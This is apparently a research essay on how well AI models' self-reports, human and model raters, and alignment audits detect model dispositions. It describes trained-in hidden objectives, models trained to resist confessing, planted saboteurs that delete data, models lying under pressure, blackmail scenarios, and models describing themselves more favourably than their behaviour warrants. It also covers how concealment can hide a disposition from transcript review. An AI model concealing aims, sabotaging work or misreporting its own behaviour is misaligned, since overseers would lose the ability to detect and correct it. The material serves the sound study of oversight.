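Model raters relied heavily on length when scoring verbosity. Their scores correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human ratings. Contreras concludes that model raters' scores nearly reduce to length, whereas people give it only moderate weight. But noise in the human ratings could account for much of the gap. Their reliability was .31, and dividing .44 by the square root of that gives an estimated correlation of .79 for perfectly reliable human ratings. People may therefore rely on length almost as much as model raters do, and a much larger set of human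 ratings would be needed to tell.

For responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with model raters' scores but only .18 with human ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model raters would have thought it worked quite well for this trait. The difference remained when Contreras controlled for the length and formatting of the replies, but it is still uncertain because it was statistically significant in only one of several tests, and only just (*p* = .042).

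### Visible to observers, missing from self-reports

Research on people suggests that self-reports should match observers' ratings for traits that are visible and not very evaluative. Verbosity fits that prediction. Observers agreed with one another about guardedness, but the models' self-reports did not match the observers' ratings, so visibility alone is not enough. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average model's, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

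The prediction therefore applies only partly to AI systems. Observers agree best about traits that show plainly in a system's replies, just as they agree best about extraversion in people. But talkative people have usually heard themselves talk and had friends remark on it, whereas a model that answers a questionnaire in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier replies. Behaviour that is obvious to observers therefore need not affect the model's self-report.

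Another possible explanation is evaluativeness. Contreras suggests that training may favour caution more strongly than wordiness, so that models describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. This is less convincing for guardedness, because the models' average self-ratings ranged from 2.77 to 4.67 on the five-point scale. It fits deference better, because every model scored below 2, describing itself as not deferential. Self-reports this similar are unlikely to correlate highly with anything else, as the finding about variance would suggest.

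The questionnaire and the raters may also have measured different things, both called guardedness. Only six of the 16 statements on the scale concern refusals or requests that someone could misuse. Others are about whether the model is "functional rather than personable" or keeps its own perspective out of its replies. The raters judged only whether a reply held back from engaging fully. A model could accurately describe itself as impersonal and still answer everything users ask.

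The main guardedness score also averages ratings over all 20 prompts, including one that asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which gives a cautious model no reason to hold back. On the four prompts designed to test guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .35, compared with −.14 across all 20. Models' self-reports might therefore be somewhat informative about their caution when a request calls for it. However, the confidence interval for the higher correlation runs from −.05 to .62, and each model had only six to nine ratings on average. On the four prompts for responsiveness, the correlation fell from .18 to −.42, which shows how unstable correlations based on so few prompts are.

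The study had only 25 models, which limits all these comparisons. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50. Several of the models also came from the same developer and probably shared training methods, so the 25 provide less information than unrelated models would. The study can show that self-reports and human ratings do not agree well on average, but it cannot reliably rank the five traits by how closely the two agree.

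The prompts also limit the results. Eighteen of the 20 were single messages, and the other two included a short exchange that Contreras had written in advance. No model had to maintain an opinion under repeated pressure or complete a long task with tools, so observers could not have seen a trait that appears only after the fifth objection or when nobody is checking the work. The responses also date from March 2026, and newer models may describe themselves differently.

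### Where the traits that matter for safety fall

Companies and regulators care more about caution, flattery, honesty, power-seeking and loyalty to hidden aims than about verbosity. The table places these dispositions on the two dimensions and includes verbosity for comparison. "Measured" means that Contreras's results support the placement, and "argued" means that the placement is based on reasoning about what the disposition involves.

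| Disposition | Visibility | Evaluativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | High (measured) | Low (argued) |
| Caution | High when a request calls for it (measured for guardedness) | Fairly high, but people disagree about how much is right (argued) |
| Flattery | Medium (argued, with some support from the results for deference) | High (argued) |
| Honesty | Low from replies alone, higher with a tool log (argued) | High (argued) |
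| Power-seeking | Medium, because the acts show more clearly than their purpose (argued) | High (argued) |
| Loyalty to hidden aims | Very low (argued) | High (argued) |

Every trait's placement on evaluativeness rests on argument rather than data, because Contreras did not ask people how desirable they found each trait. Researchers could measure desirability by asking a separate group, as Tissera and colleagues did for descriptions of students. Visibility is harder to measure. Agreement between raters is a useful sign that a trait is visible, but raters can also agree because they make the same mistake.

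The evidence that observers can see a trait is strongest for caution. Refusals and warnings appear in the reply itself, and human and model raters largely agreed about which models held back. They might agree less about whether a model was too cautious, because that also depends on how much caution each rater wants. An observer who needs consistent ratings should therefore ask raters first what the assistant did, and only later whether it was right.

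Flattery is only partly visible in a transcript. Observers can see that an assistant praised a business plan, but the praise is flattery only if the plan did not deserve it, and they may be no better than the user at judging business plans. The closest trait in the study is deference, on which raters agreed least. Deference is broader than flattery because it includes accepting the user's framing of a question, even without praise or agreement. A tester can make flattery easier to see by submitting the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the praise is consistently warmer for the user's own plan, the assistant is responding to the person, however good or bad the plan is.

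Honesty is harder to see in the reply itself, because "all tests passed" looks the same whether it is true or false. A reader can check a claim like that against a tool log, but some statements have no such record. If an assistant says it is unsure about a medical question, a reader cannot easily find out whether it withheld a confident answer.

Power-seeking is a tendency to acquire more access, resources or influence than a task requires. An agent's commands may show that it created an administrator account. But the agent may have needed the account to install a program, and a reader who does not know the system well cannot tell whether a more limited account would have been enough. The disposition is easier to recognize if the agent repeatedly takes more access than it needs across unrelated tasks.

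Loyalty to hidden aims is probably the least visible of these dispositions, because it involves concealment. Suppose someone has trained an assistant to secretly favour one supplier whenever it compares prices. A careful assistant would favour that supplier only when the offers were close, so a reader could read any single transcript closely and see nothing wrong. She might find the pattern by comparing hundreds of recommendations, or by swapping the suppliers' names and asking again.

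Connelly and Ones found that disagreement between observers explained the low accuracy of agreeableness ratings better than concealment did. This finding gives little reason to discount concealment by an AI assistant, because most of the people in their samples had no particular reason to deceive the friends and relatives who rated them. An assistant with a hidden aim would have such a reason in every conversation where the aim mattered.

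## What the system's own account adds

An observer who cannot find a hidden disposition in the transcripts can ask the assistant about it. Psychologists often study people by asking them about themselves. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports that 70 per cent of the personality assessment studies in one journal's 2003 volume relied on self-reports alone.

### Why agreement counts as evidence for people

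Suppose researchers ask a woman and her brother separately whether she worries a lot, and both say she does. She is thinking of the nights she lies awake, and he of the phone calls he gets before her exams. Either could be mistaken, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake from different evidence, so their agreement is evidence that she worries a lot.

It is weaker evidence if both of them are repeating a family label, such as "the nervous one". A simple formula separates the two ways in which self-reports and other people's ratings can come to agree:

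r_so = v_s·v_o + e_s·e_o

Here *r_so* is the self-other agreement across many people. The terms *v_s* and *v_o* are the correlations of self-reports and of others' ratings with the real trait, and *e_s* and *e_o* are their correlations with a shared source of error unrelated to the trait. If both kinds of rating correlate .60 with the trait and share no error, their agreement is .36. Their agreement is also .36 if neither correlates with the trait and both correlate .60 with the family's label. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a separate measure of how people behave.

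### Who knows what about a person

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people should judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, but less accurately on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because it is hard to be objective about oneself when so much is at stake. Self-reports should therefore be most trustworthy for traits that are both hard to observe and neutral. The two predictions conflict for a trait that is hard to observe and widely condemned, such as disloyalty.

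In a test of the model, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. The participants also took an intelligence test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and talked on camera for two minutes about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*. Coders then looked for signs of anxiety in the videos, such as nervous hand movements.

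The results matched the predictions. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, about equally accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness, and less accurate for intelligence and creativity. Vazire adds in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), that friends and relatives rated the participants more highly than the participants rated themselves. They still ranked people more accurately because their flattery was roughly in proportion to the person's real qualities. Vazire explains in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that some people overestimated themselves on these traits and others underestimated themselves, so the self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality.

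Vazire and Mehl had earlier compared the two views with behaviour in daily life. They had 80 students carry a device that recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days. Research assistants coded 20 behaviours from about 300 usable recordings per student. The students had already rated how often they did each one compared with the average person, and their friends, parents and partners rated them too. The table shows how well the ratings correlated with the recordings for some of the behaviours.

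| Behaviour | Self-ratings | Combined ratings by friends and family |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Average of all 20 | .26 | .26 |

On average, the two views were equally accurate. A single friend did almost as well as the combined group, at .23, so averaging several raters does not explain why the two views were equal. The differences for particular behaviours are less certain, because only three of the 20 were statistically significant, and one of those was for arguing, which the recorder picked up in 0.2 per cent of recordings.

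Self-ratings and other people's ratings also contained different information. Adding either to the other raised the share of variance explained by an average of four percentage points. But the 61 people whom Vazire and Mehl asked beforehand had expected self-ratings to be clearly more accurate for all of the 25 everyday behaviours except laughing.

### Whether a model has an inside view

People's self-reports are useful because people have several sources of information about themselves. An AI model lacks some of these sources and has only partial access to others.

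One source of self-knowledge is memory, which a model lacks when it answers a questionnaire in a fresh conversation. A developer could give the model its own logs, but anyone else who read them would have the same information.

People also know about thoughts they never express, such as a lie they considered and decided against. A model might have something similar, since its internal activity contains information that is absent from its reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that a model can, with suitable questioning, report facts about its own processing that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. Even if the hypothesis is true, such reports may not help much with dispositions. The internal activity behind one reply might show that the model is about to refuse without showing how often it refuses across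 a thousand different requests.

A model can also learn about itself when developers correct its replies during training, but they do not normally reward it for describing its own tendencies accurately. Most of what it learns about AI assistants comes from text about AI assistants in general.

Finally, a person who fills in a questionnaire is still the same person the next day and can try to live up to the answers. A model may answer under one system prompt and work under another, with no memory of its answers.

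### Twelve entries, nine tests and fifteen ways of predicting

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. It covered six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It ran each larger model both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

Six of the nine tests covered demographic bias in decisions, the use of forbidden tools under pressure, general knowledge, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing answers that earn points over true ones, and lying under pressure. Two used an airline's customer service agent and recorded how often it broke company policy or passed the customer to a human. The last used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die.

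Each test measured behaviour under a range of conditions. In the test of giving in, for example, a condition was an academic subject. The model answered 20 questions on the subject, the user disputed its correct answers, and the researchers recorded what share of these answers it abandoned. They also had the model predict this share for every subject, and then correlated the predictions with the results. The correlations therefore show whether a model knows in which situations it gives in more often. They do not show whether the models that give in most also describe themselves that way. (Contreras's study, which did compare models with one another, found almost no correlation between their self-reports and human ratings.)

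Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 methods of prediction. The table gives the average correlations for ten of them.

| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | .04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| Descriptions of two situations | The model, choosing where it would do more of something | .22 |
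| The model's record under other conditions | The model, about itself | .19 |
| The model's record under other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), about the model | .28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | .24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself, averaged | .35 |
| The model's behaviour in newly written scenarios of the same kind | The researchers, about the model | .14 |
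| The other models' measured behaviour | The researchers, about the model | .53 |

Self-reports based on a description alone predicted almost nothing, partly because models often gave the same answer for every condition, which Blandfort and Pawar scored as zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject. A developer can't use an answer like that to decide where to look for problems.

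Giving models the exact test items raised the correlation to .24, but the improvement did not depend on self-knowledge. Models did just as well when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general" (.28, a difference well within the margin of error). Each model's predictions about itself also fitted its own behaviour (.27) only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (.25).

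The outside analyst's advantage is statistically significant, but it could mean only that Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading records than most of the models in the study. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was .24 for a model's own record and .25 for the other models' records. A model's record is useful evidence, but the model has no special skill in reading it.

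The models often had distinctive behaviour to predict. The share of reliably measured variation that was specific to one model was only about 4 per cent in the knowledge test, because all the models found the same subjects hard, but about 97 per cent in the test of airline policy. Yet models that saw the airline test items still predicted their own behaviour at only .11. In such tests, a model sees only the opening of the conversation, so it may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast.

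Watching behaviour did not always work better than asking. Samples of each model's behaviour in newly written scenarios predicted the test results at only .14 on average, though at .56 for scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts. Asking an assistant about the relevant situations can teach an observer more than testing it in other ones.

### A favourable lean

The models also described themselves too favourably. On average, they predicted 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a higher score is better, they predicted scores 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description.

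This differs from Vazire's findings about people, who erred in both directions on evaluative traits. Friends flatter a person more than he flatters himself, whereas a model describes itself more favourably than it describes other assistants.

Asking models about AI agents in general removes much of this bias but does not make the typical estimate more accurate. Across all nine tests, the average size of the error was 25 percentage points when models were asked about themselves and 27 when they were asked about agents in general. In the test where models could earn points by choosing a wrong answer, they underestimated their own rate by only 2 percentage points, while their estimates for agents in general were 31 percentage points too high.

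Larger models' self-reports did not clearly predict their behaviour better than smaller models' did. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the larger models' advantage was only .02, with a confidence interval from −.12 to +.17. That interval leaves room for a real improvement, and newer models might show one.

### When a prompt changes the description alone

*Strangers to Themselves* asked about specific behaviour, whereas *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard human questionnaires on personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks from psychology. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over for a reward, at the risk of finding a bad card. Others measured social bias, overconfidence and whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

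About 24 per cent of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement with the human direction varied with model size. It was 82 per cent for the largest Qwen model and 68 per cent for GPT-4o, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

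Chance alone would make only about 5 per cent of the links significant, so these figures suggest that the self-reports had some connection with behaviour. But they also show that an observer can't interpret the self-reports using what she knows about people. An agreeable person may tend to go along with others, but a model that describes itself as agreeable may not. Han and colleagues also analysed each model separately, testing whether changes in its answers across prompts or runs went with changes in its behaviour, whereas studies of people usually compare different people.

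In a second experiment, Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (estimated effect 3.95), but their tendency to give in to the user hardly changed (0.03). A company that relied on the questionnaire would have thought its prompt had changed the assistant's behaviour.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Several trained a tendency into a model and then asked the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to choose the riskier of two lotteries. The training examples contained only choices, yet the models called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to weight the features of each option by randomly generated amounts,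 and the models could report these weights without seeing their own choices. Models can report even discreditable tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a model trained on insecure code that wrote, "The code I write is insecure".

The mechanism behind accurate self-reports may be simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small addition to a model's weights can produce them, as can pushing its internal activity in a single direction. The same change might make the model both choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking. That link is useful to an observer whether or not it counts as introspection. But each direction was specific to one domain, so a model that correctly reports its attitude to gambling may still misreport how honest it is.

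Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, offer the best-known evidence of privileged access. They trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second letter or whether a choice favoured wealth. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model had information about itself that the second lacked, it should predict its own replies better.

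| Model whose replies are predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it did not come from one model being more capable. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its replies, without telling it anything about the change. Its predictions matched its new replies 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent.

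The result has limits that matter for judging character. The models could not predict features of longer replies, such as their length or the main character's name in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

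A model's explanation of a decision can also help others predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

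gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 75 per cent of the time without the explanation and 82 per cent with it, the gain would be 7 points out of a possible 25, or 28 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

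Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men again, which an observer who believed the explanation would not have predicted.

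### Why the results differ

Some researchers have repeated the comparison between a model and an outsider and found that the model had no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Both improved substantially, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that models' judgements about grammar did not reveal privileged knowledge of the probabilities they assign to sentences. It also warns that a model may predict itself better than a very different model can simply because the two learn differently, so a fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model.

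*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite result for internal processing. After training, models explained their own computations better than other, more capable models explained them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

The most useful distinction is between a model's ability to predict one of its replies and its ability to describe its tendencies across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested both in the same models. After the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. The correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from .18 to .19. Three other models showed much the same pattern.

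Blandfort and Pawar suggest that information about the next reply is already present in the activity that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. A tendency to give in on some subjects more than others exists only in how the model would respond to many separate prompts. They did not look inside the models to test this, but the idea fits the results of Mayne and colleagues, because each explanation in that study concerned one decision and the predictions concerned cases that differed from it in at most two features.

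The planted tendencies are harder to fit into this account, since being risk-seeking is a general disposition. They also differ from ordinary tendencies because the researchers had just trained the model towards one simple pattern, often with many consistent examples. An ordinary assistant acquires its caution through several stages of training that also teach it how to talk about itself, so its description of itself can more easily differ from its behaviour.

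Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that some of their trained models partly described what they had been like before the training.

A model may also have the right information and withhold it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit their factual errors. When questioned later, the models were more likely to confess to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when a prompt pressed them to conceal those objectives. The training seems to have made the models more willing to report an aim, which is different from knowing how often they would act on it.

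### When a self-report should change an observer's mind

A likelihood ratio can show how much weight a self-report deserves. Suppose an observer thinks an assistant is equally likely to be firm or pliable under pressure, and asks it whether it would admit that a test had failed. If 98 per cent of firm assistants and 95 per cent of pliable ones say yes, the likelihood ratio is 98/95, or 1.03. A "yes" then raises the probability that this assistant is firm from 50 to 51 per cent.

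If the assistant instead says it might hide the failure, the ratio is 2/5 and the probability falls to 29 per cent. These figures are invented, but whenever nearly all assistants give the favourable answer, an unfavourable one is more informative.

Pressing for confessions is still not a good idea. When Blandfort and Pawar tried prompts that made models admit to more bad behaviour, the admissions tracked actual behaviour less well. An observer should ask several assistants the same neutral question and note whether one answers differently.

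An observer can also give more weight to a self-report about a specific decision if she can check it. If an assistant says that it refused a request because the user mentioned a neighbour's shed, she can remove that detail and send the request again. A general statement such as "I value honesty" gives her nothing comparable to test. If she is looking for a trait like loyalty to a hidden aim, a denial should hardly change her view, because an assistant with such an aim would have the strongest reason to deny it.

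Agreement between an assistant's self-report and a model rater deserves particular suspicion because both models have learned from much the same text about AI assistants, including what people say about particular ones. Suppose a rater recognizes an assistant whose developer has a reputation for caution and scores it as cautious, and the assistant describes itself as cautious too. In the formula for agreement, the self-reports might be unrelated to real caution (*v_s* = 0) and the ratings moderately related to it (*v_o* = .50), while both correlate .60 with reputation. Agreement would then be 0 × .50 + .60 × .60 = .36, the same as for two good and independent views.

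Blandfort and Pawar found direct signs of such a shared picture in models' self-reports. In the test of demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated .74 with one another but only .35 with each model's own behaviour. They did not measure how far model raters share this picture, but an observer can check her own rater by comparing its scores for one assistant across many situations with that assistant's self-reports, and then with other assistants' self-reports. If the scores match the other assistants' self-reports just as well, their match with the assistant's own self-reports is no evidence that either the rater or the assistant has information specific to that assistant.

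## How well observers do when the right answer is known

When a model rater's scores match an assistant's self-report, both may be right or may simply reflect the assistant's reputation. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a trait in the assistant, because they then know the right answer before anyone reads a transcript.

Researchers can plant a trait in a model by describing it in a system prompt that the observers don't see. This is quick enough that one researcher can set the trait at several levels and create a hundred targets in an afternoon. But each target's prompt describes the trait, so the target may do little more than act out that description. Training the trait into the model takes longer, but then nothing in the conversation describes it. Training can also damage the model or leave traces that an ordinary disposition would not.

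### Traits planted by prompt

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, created 100 targets by giving GPT-4o a name, an age, a gender and a list of adjectives. The adjectives set each of the five standard personality traits at one of six levels. Those for the second-lowest level of extraversion, for example, might include "timid, silent, unsociable". Each target had five conversations with each of 15 observers, also GPT-4o, which played the target's friends, relatives or colleagues. Each observer then used the transcripts of its own conversations to rate the target on 50 statements.

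Huang and Hadfi averaged the 15 observers' ratings and compared the averages with the assigned levels. They also had 16 people read five conversations each and rate the target. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Trait | Assigned level and model observers | Assigned level and self-report | Human readers and model observers | Human readers and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .55 | .97 | .48 | −.25 |
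| Conscientiousness | .85 | .95 | .43 | .47 |
| Extraversion | .84 | .95 | .76 | .79 |
| Agreeableness | .84 | .94 | .85 | .63 |
| Neuroticism | .86 | .93 | .42 | .22 |

The self-reports are nearly perfect because the targets answered the questionnaire with the adjectives still in their prompts. They can therefore stand in for the assigned levels, and the last column shows roughly how well people recovered those levels. People did well on extraversion and poorly on neuroticism and openness. With only 16 ratings, however, even the .47 for conscientiousness is compatible with no correlation. People also had far less to read than the 15 model observers combined.

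Accuracy improved as model observers were added, up to about five to seven, but it hardly improved for openness. Each additional observer also brought five new conversations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing more behaviour rather than from averaging more judgments.

A model can fail to show a trait it was assigned. A target called Ethan was assigned the lowest possible level of agreeableness and rated itself 1.7 out of 5, but observers rated it 3.0. In the conversation that Huang and Hadfi print, Ethan offers a colleague cautious, rather unhelpful advice and apologizes for it. The observers' rating was wrong by the assigned level, but it seems a fair description of what Ethan did. Across all the targets, observers rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the targets rated themselves. A few adjectives may not be enough to overcome the agreeable manner that models learn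 in post-training.

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, used much more detailed prompts. A model turned each of 290 real people's answers to a 60-item questionnaire into a description of about 1,000 words. A second model played that person in a life-story interview with 24 questions. A third model read only the interview and predicted the person's answers to the questionnaire. The predicted scores correlated .75 on average with the person's own, ranging from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When the third model read the description instead of the interview, the correlation was .88, so the interview retained most of the information in the description.

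Earlier studies that inferred personality from text by real people reached correlations of about .37 to .53. Wigler and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with theirs. A real person's character affects only parts of a life story, whereas the model had a description of every trait the rater would later score, and its task was to portray someone who fitted that description.

People and model raters can agree very closely when a trait is plain. In *Stable Personas* by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), seven models played people with strong, moderate or weak signs of ADHD, a condition that affects attention and impulse control, and wrote about a working day. Three model raters scored the texts from 0 to 36 without seeing the prompts. Five psychologists scored 20 of the texts in the same way, and the average scores of the two groups agreed at .95, where 1 is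 perfect agreement. (The confidence interval runs from .57 to .99.)

Much of this agreement comes from how far apart the planted levels are. The model raters gave an average score of 0.4 to texts with weak signs, 15.6 to those with moderate signs and 20.0 to those with strong signs. If the scores follow bell curves, a text with moderate signs would outscore one with weak signs almost every time, but a text with strong signs would outscore one with moderate signs only about 83 per cent of the time.

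The task can also make a trait easier to see. In a follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the writing task for the planted personas mentioned ADHD. The model raters' agreement with one another was .92 for texts about a school day but .72 for free conversations about one. In the free conversations, the scores of the strong personas also fell by 4 points over nine exchanges. When the other speaker asked fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework, the scores fell by only 0.1. The free conversations may have drifted to subjects where inattention doesn't show, in which case the persona itself may not have faded.

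### Testing for a behaviour the observer can name

In these studies, the raters knew which traits to score. With Bloom, a tool from Anthropic's research programme, a researcher also describes the behaviour in advance. AI models then invent situations that might bring it out, hold the conversations, and score each transcript from 1 to 10.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested their tool, Bloom, by using system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation. They ran 50 conversations with each quirky model and 50 with the same model without the prompt. The judge model that scored the transcripts did not see the prompt. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the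 prompted one, so the judge was right not to separate them.

The best judge's scores correlated at .86 with the researchers' own scores for 40 transcripts. Which model held the conversations also mattered. For the peppy quirk, Claude Opus 4.1 drew out a difference of about six points between the quirky and ordinary versions, while GPT-5 drew out only one. A judge given only GPT-5's transcripts would have had little to detect.

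### Traits planted by training

An observer who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task. Researchers study this with audits, in which a person or AI model questions a target model and tries to work out what is unusual about it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of people who investigated the model without knowing its aim found it. With four teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The result also doesn't show how often the same teams would suspect a model that has no hidden aim.

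People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so researchers have begun to use AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

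The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and write its system prompt, and in most versions of the test it also had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the success rates for some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
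| The target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The target writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| The target continues many replies that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity that should make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to write a large variety of prompts. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

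The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits when the target had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. The rate was 22.2 per cent when the target had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training.

The scoring is generous because an audit counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours and picked ten at random would succeed 71 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have the list, so its results are better than a comparison with that figure suggests. But a company given ten guesses about its own model would still have to find out which of them, if any, was true. All 56 targets had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure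 how often the auditor would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

### Reading transcripts, asking questions and looking inside

AuditBench also allows a comparison between reading a model's transcripts and questioning the model directly. The earlier test conversations came from Petri, another of Anthropic's tools. In Petri, one model invents a situation and plays both the user and any software the target tries to operate. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each target and gave the auditor the 50 transcripts its judge scored as most concerning or bizarre.

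With these transcripts, the auditor recognized some behaviours more often and others less often. In 41 of 64 audits, it recognized targets that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, compared with 17 when it could only chat. But in only 37 of 64 audits did it recognize targets that withheld information to protect animals, compared with 60 when it could only chat. Auditors that read the summaries asked the target roughly a third as many questions, and often used them to follow up suspicions that came from Petri, such as a wish for self-preservation. They could also misread good evidence. The summaries for one target directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the auditors mistook it for flattery.

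Tools that inspect a model's internals gave mixed results. Among targets with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for those that had learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent for those that had learned from example conversations. Among targets with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

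In one case where these tools helped, the target was critical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 audits. With a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognizable topics, the auditor found it in 8 of 16. The tool revealed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. With two of the tools that only prompted the target, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16.

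Access to a target's internal activity can also produce false leads. When the researchers altered this activity to make targets more honest, the targets often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

### An audit that included benign models

To count false alarms, researchers need targets without the planted trait. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to identify them.

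He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker because there were only two benign models. He raised no false alarms, but by the formula for a clean record, his false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent.

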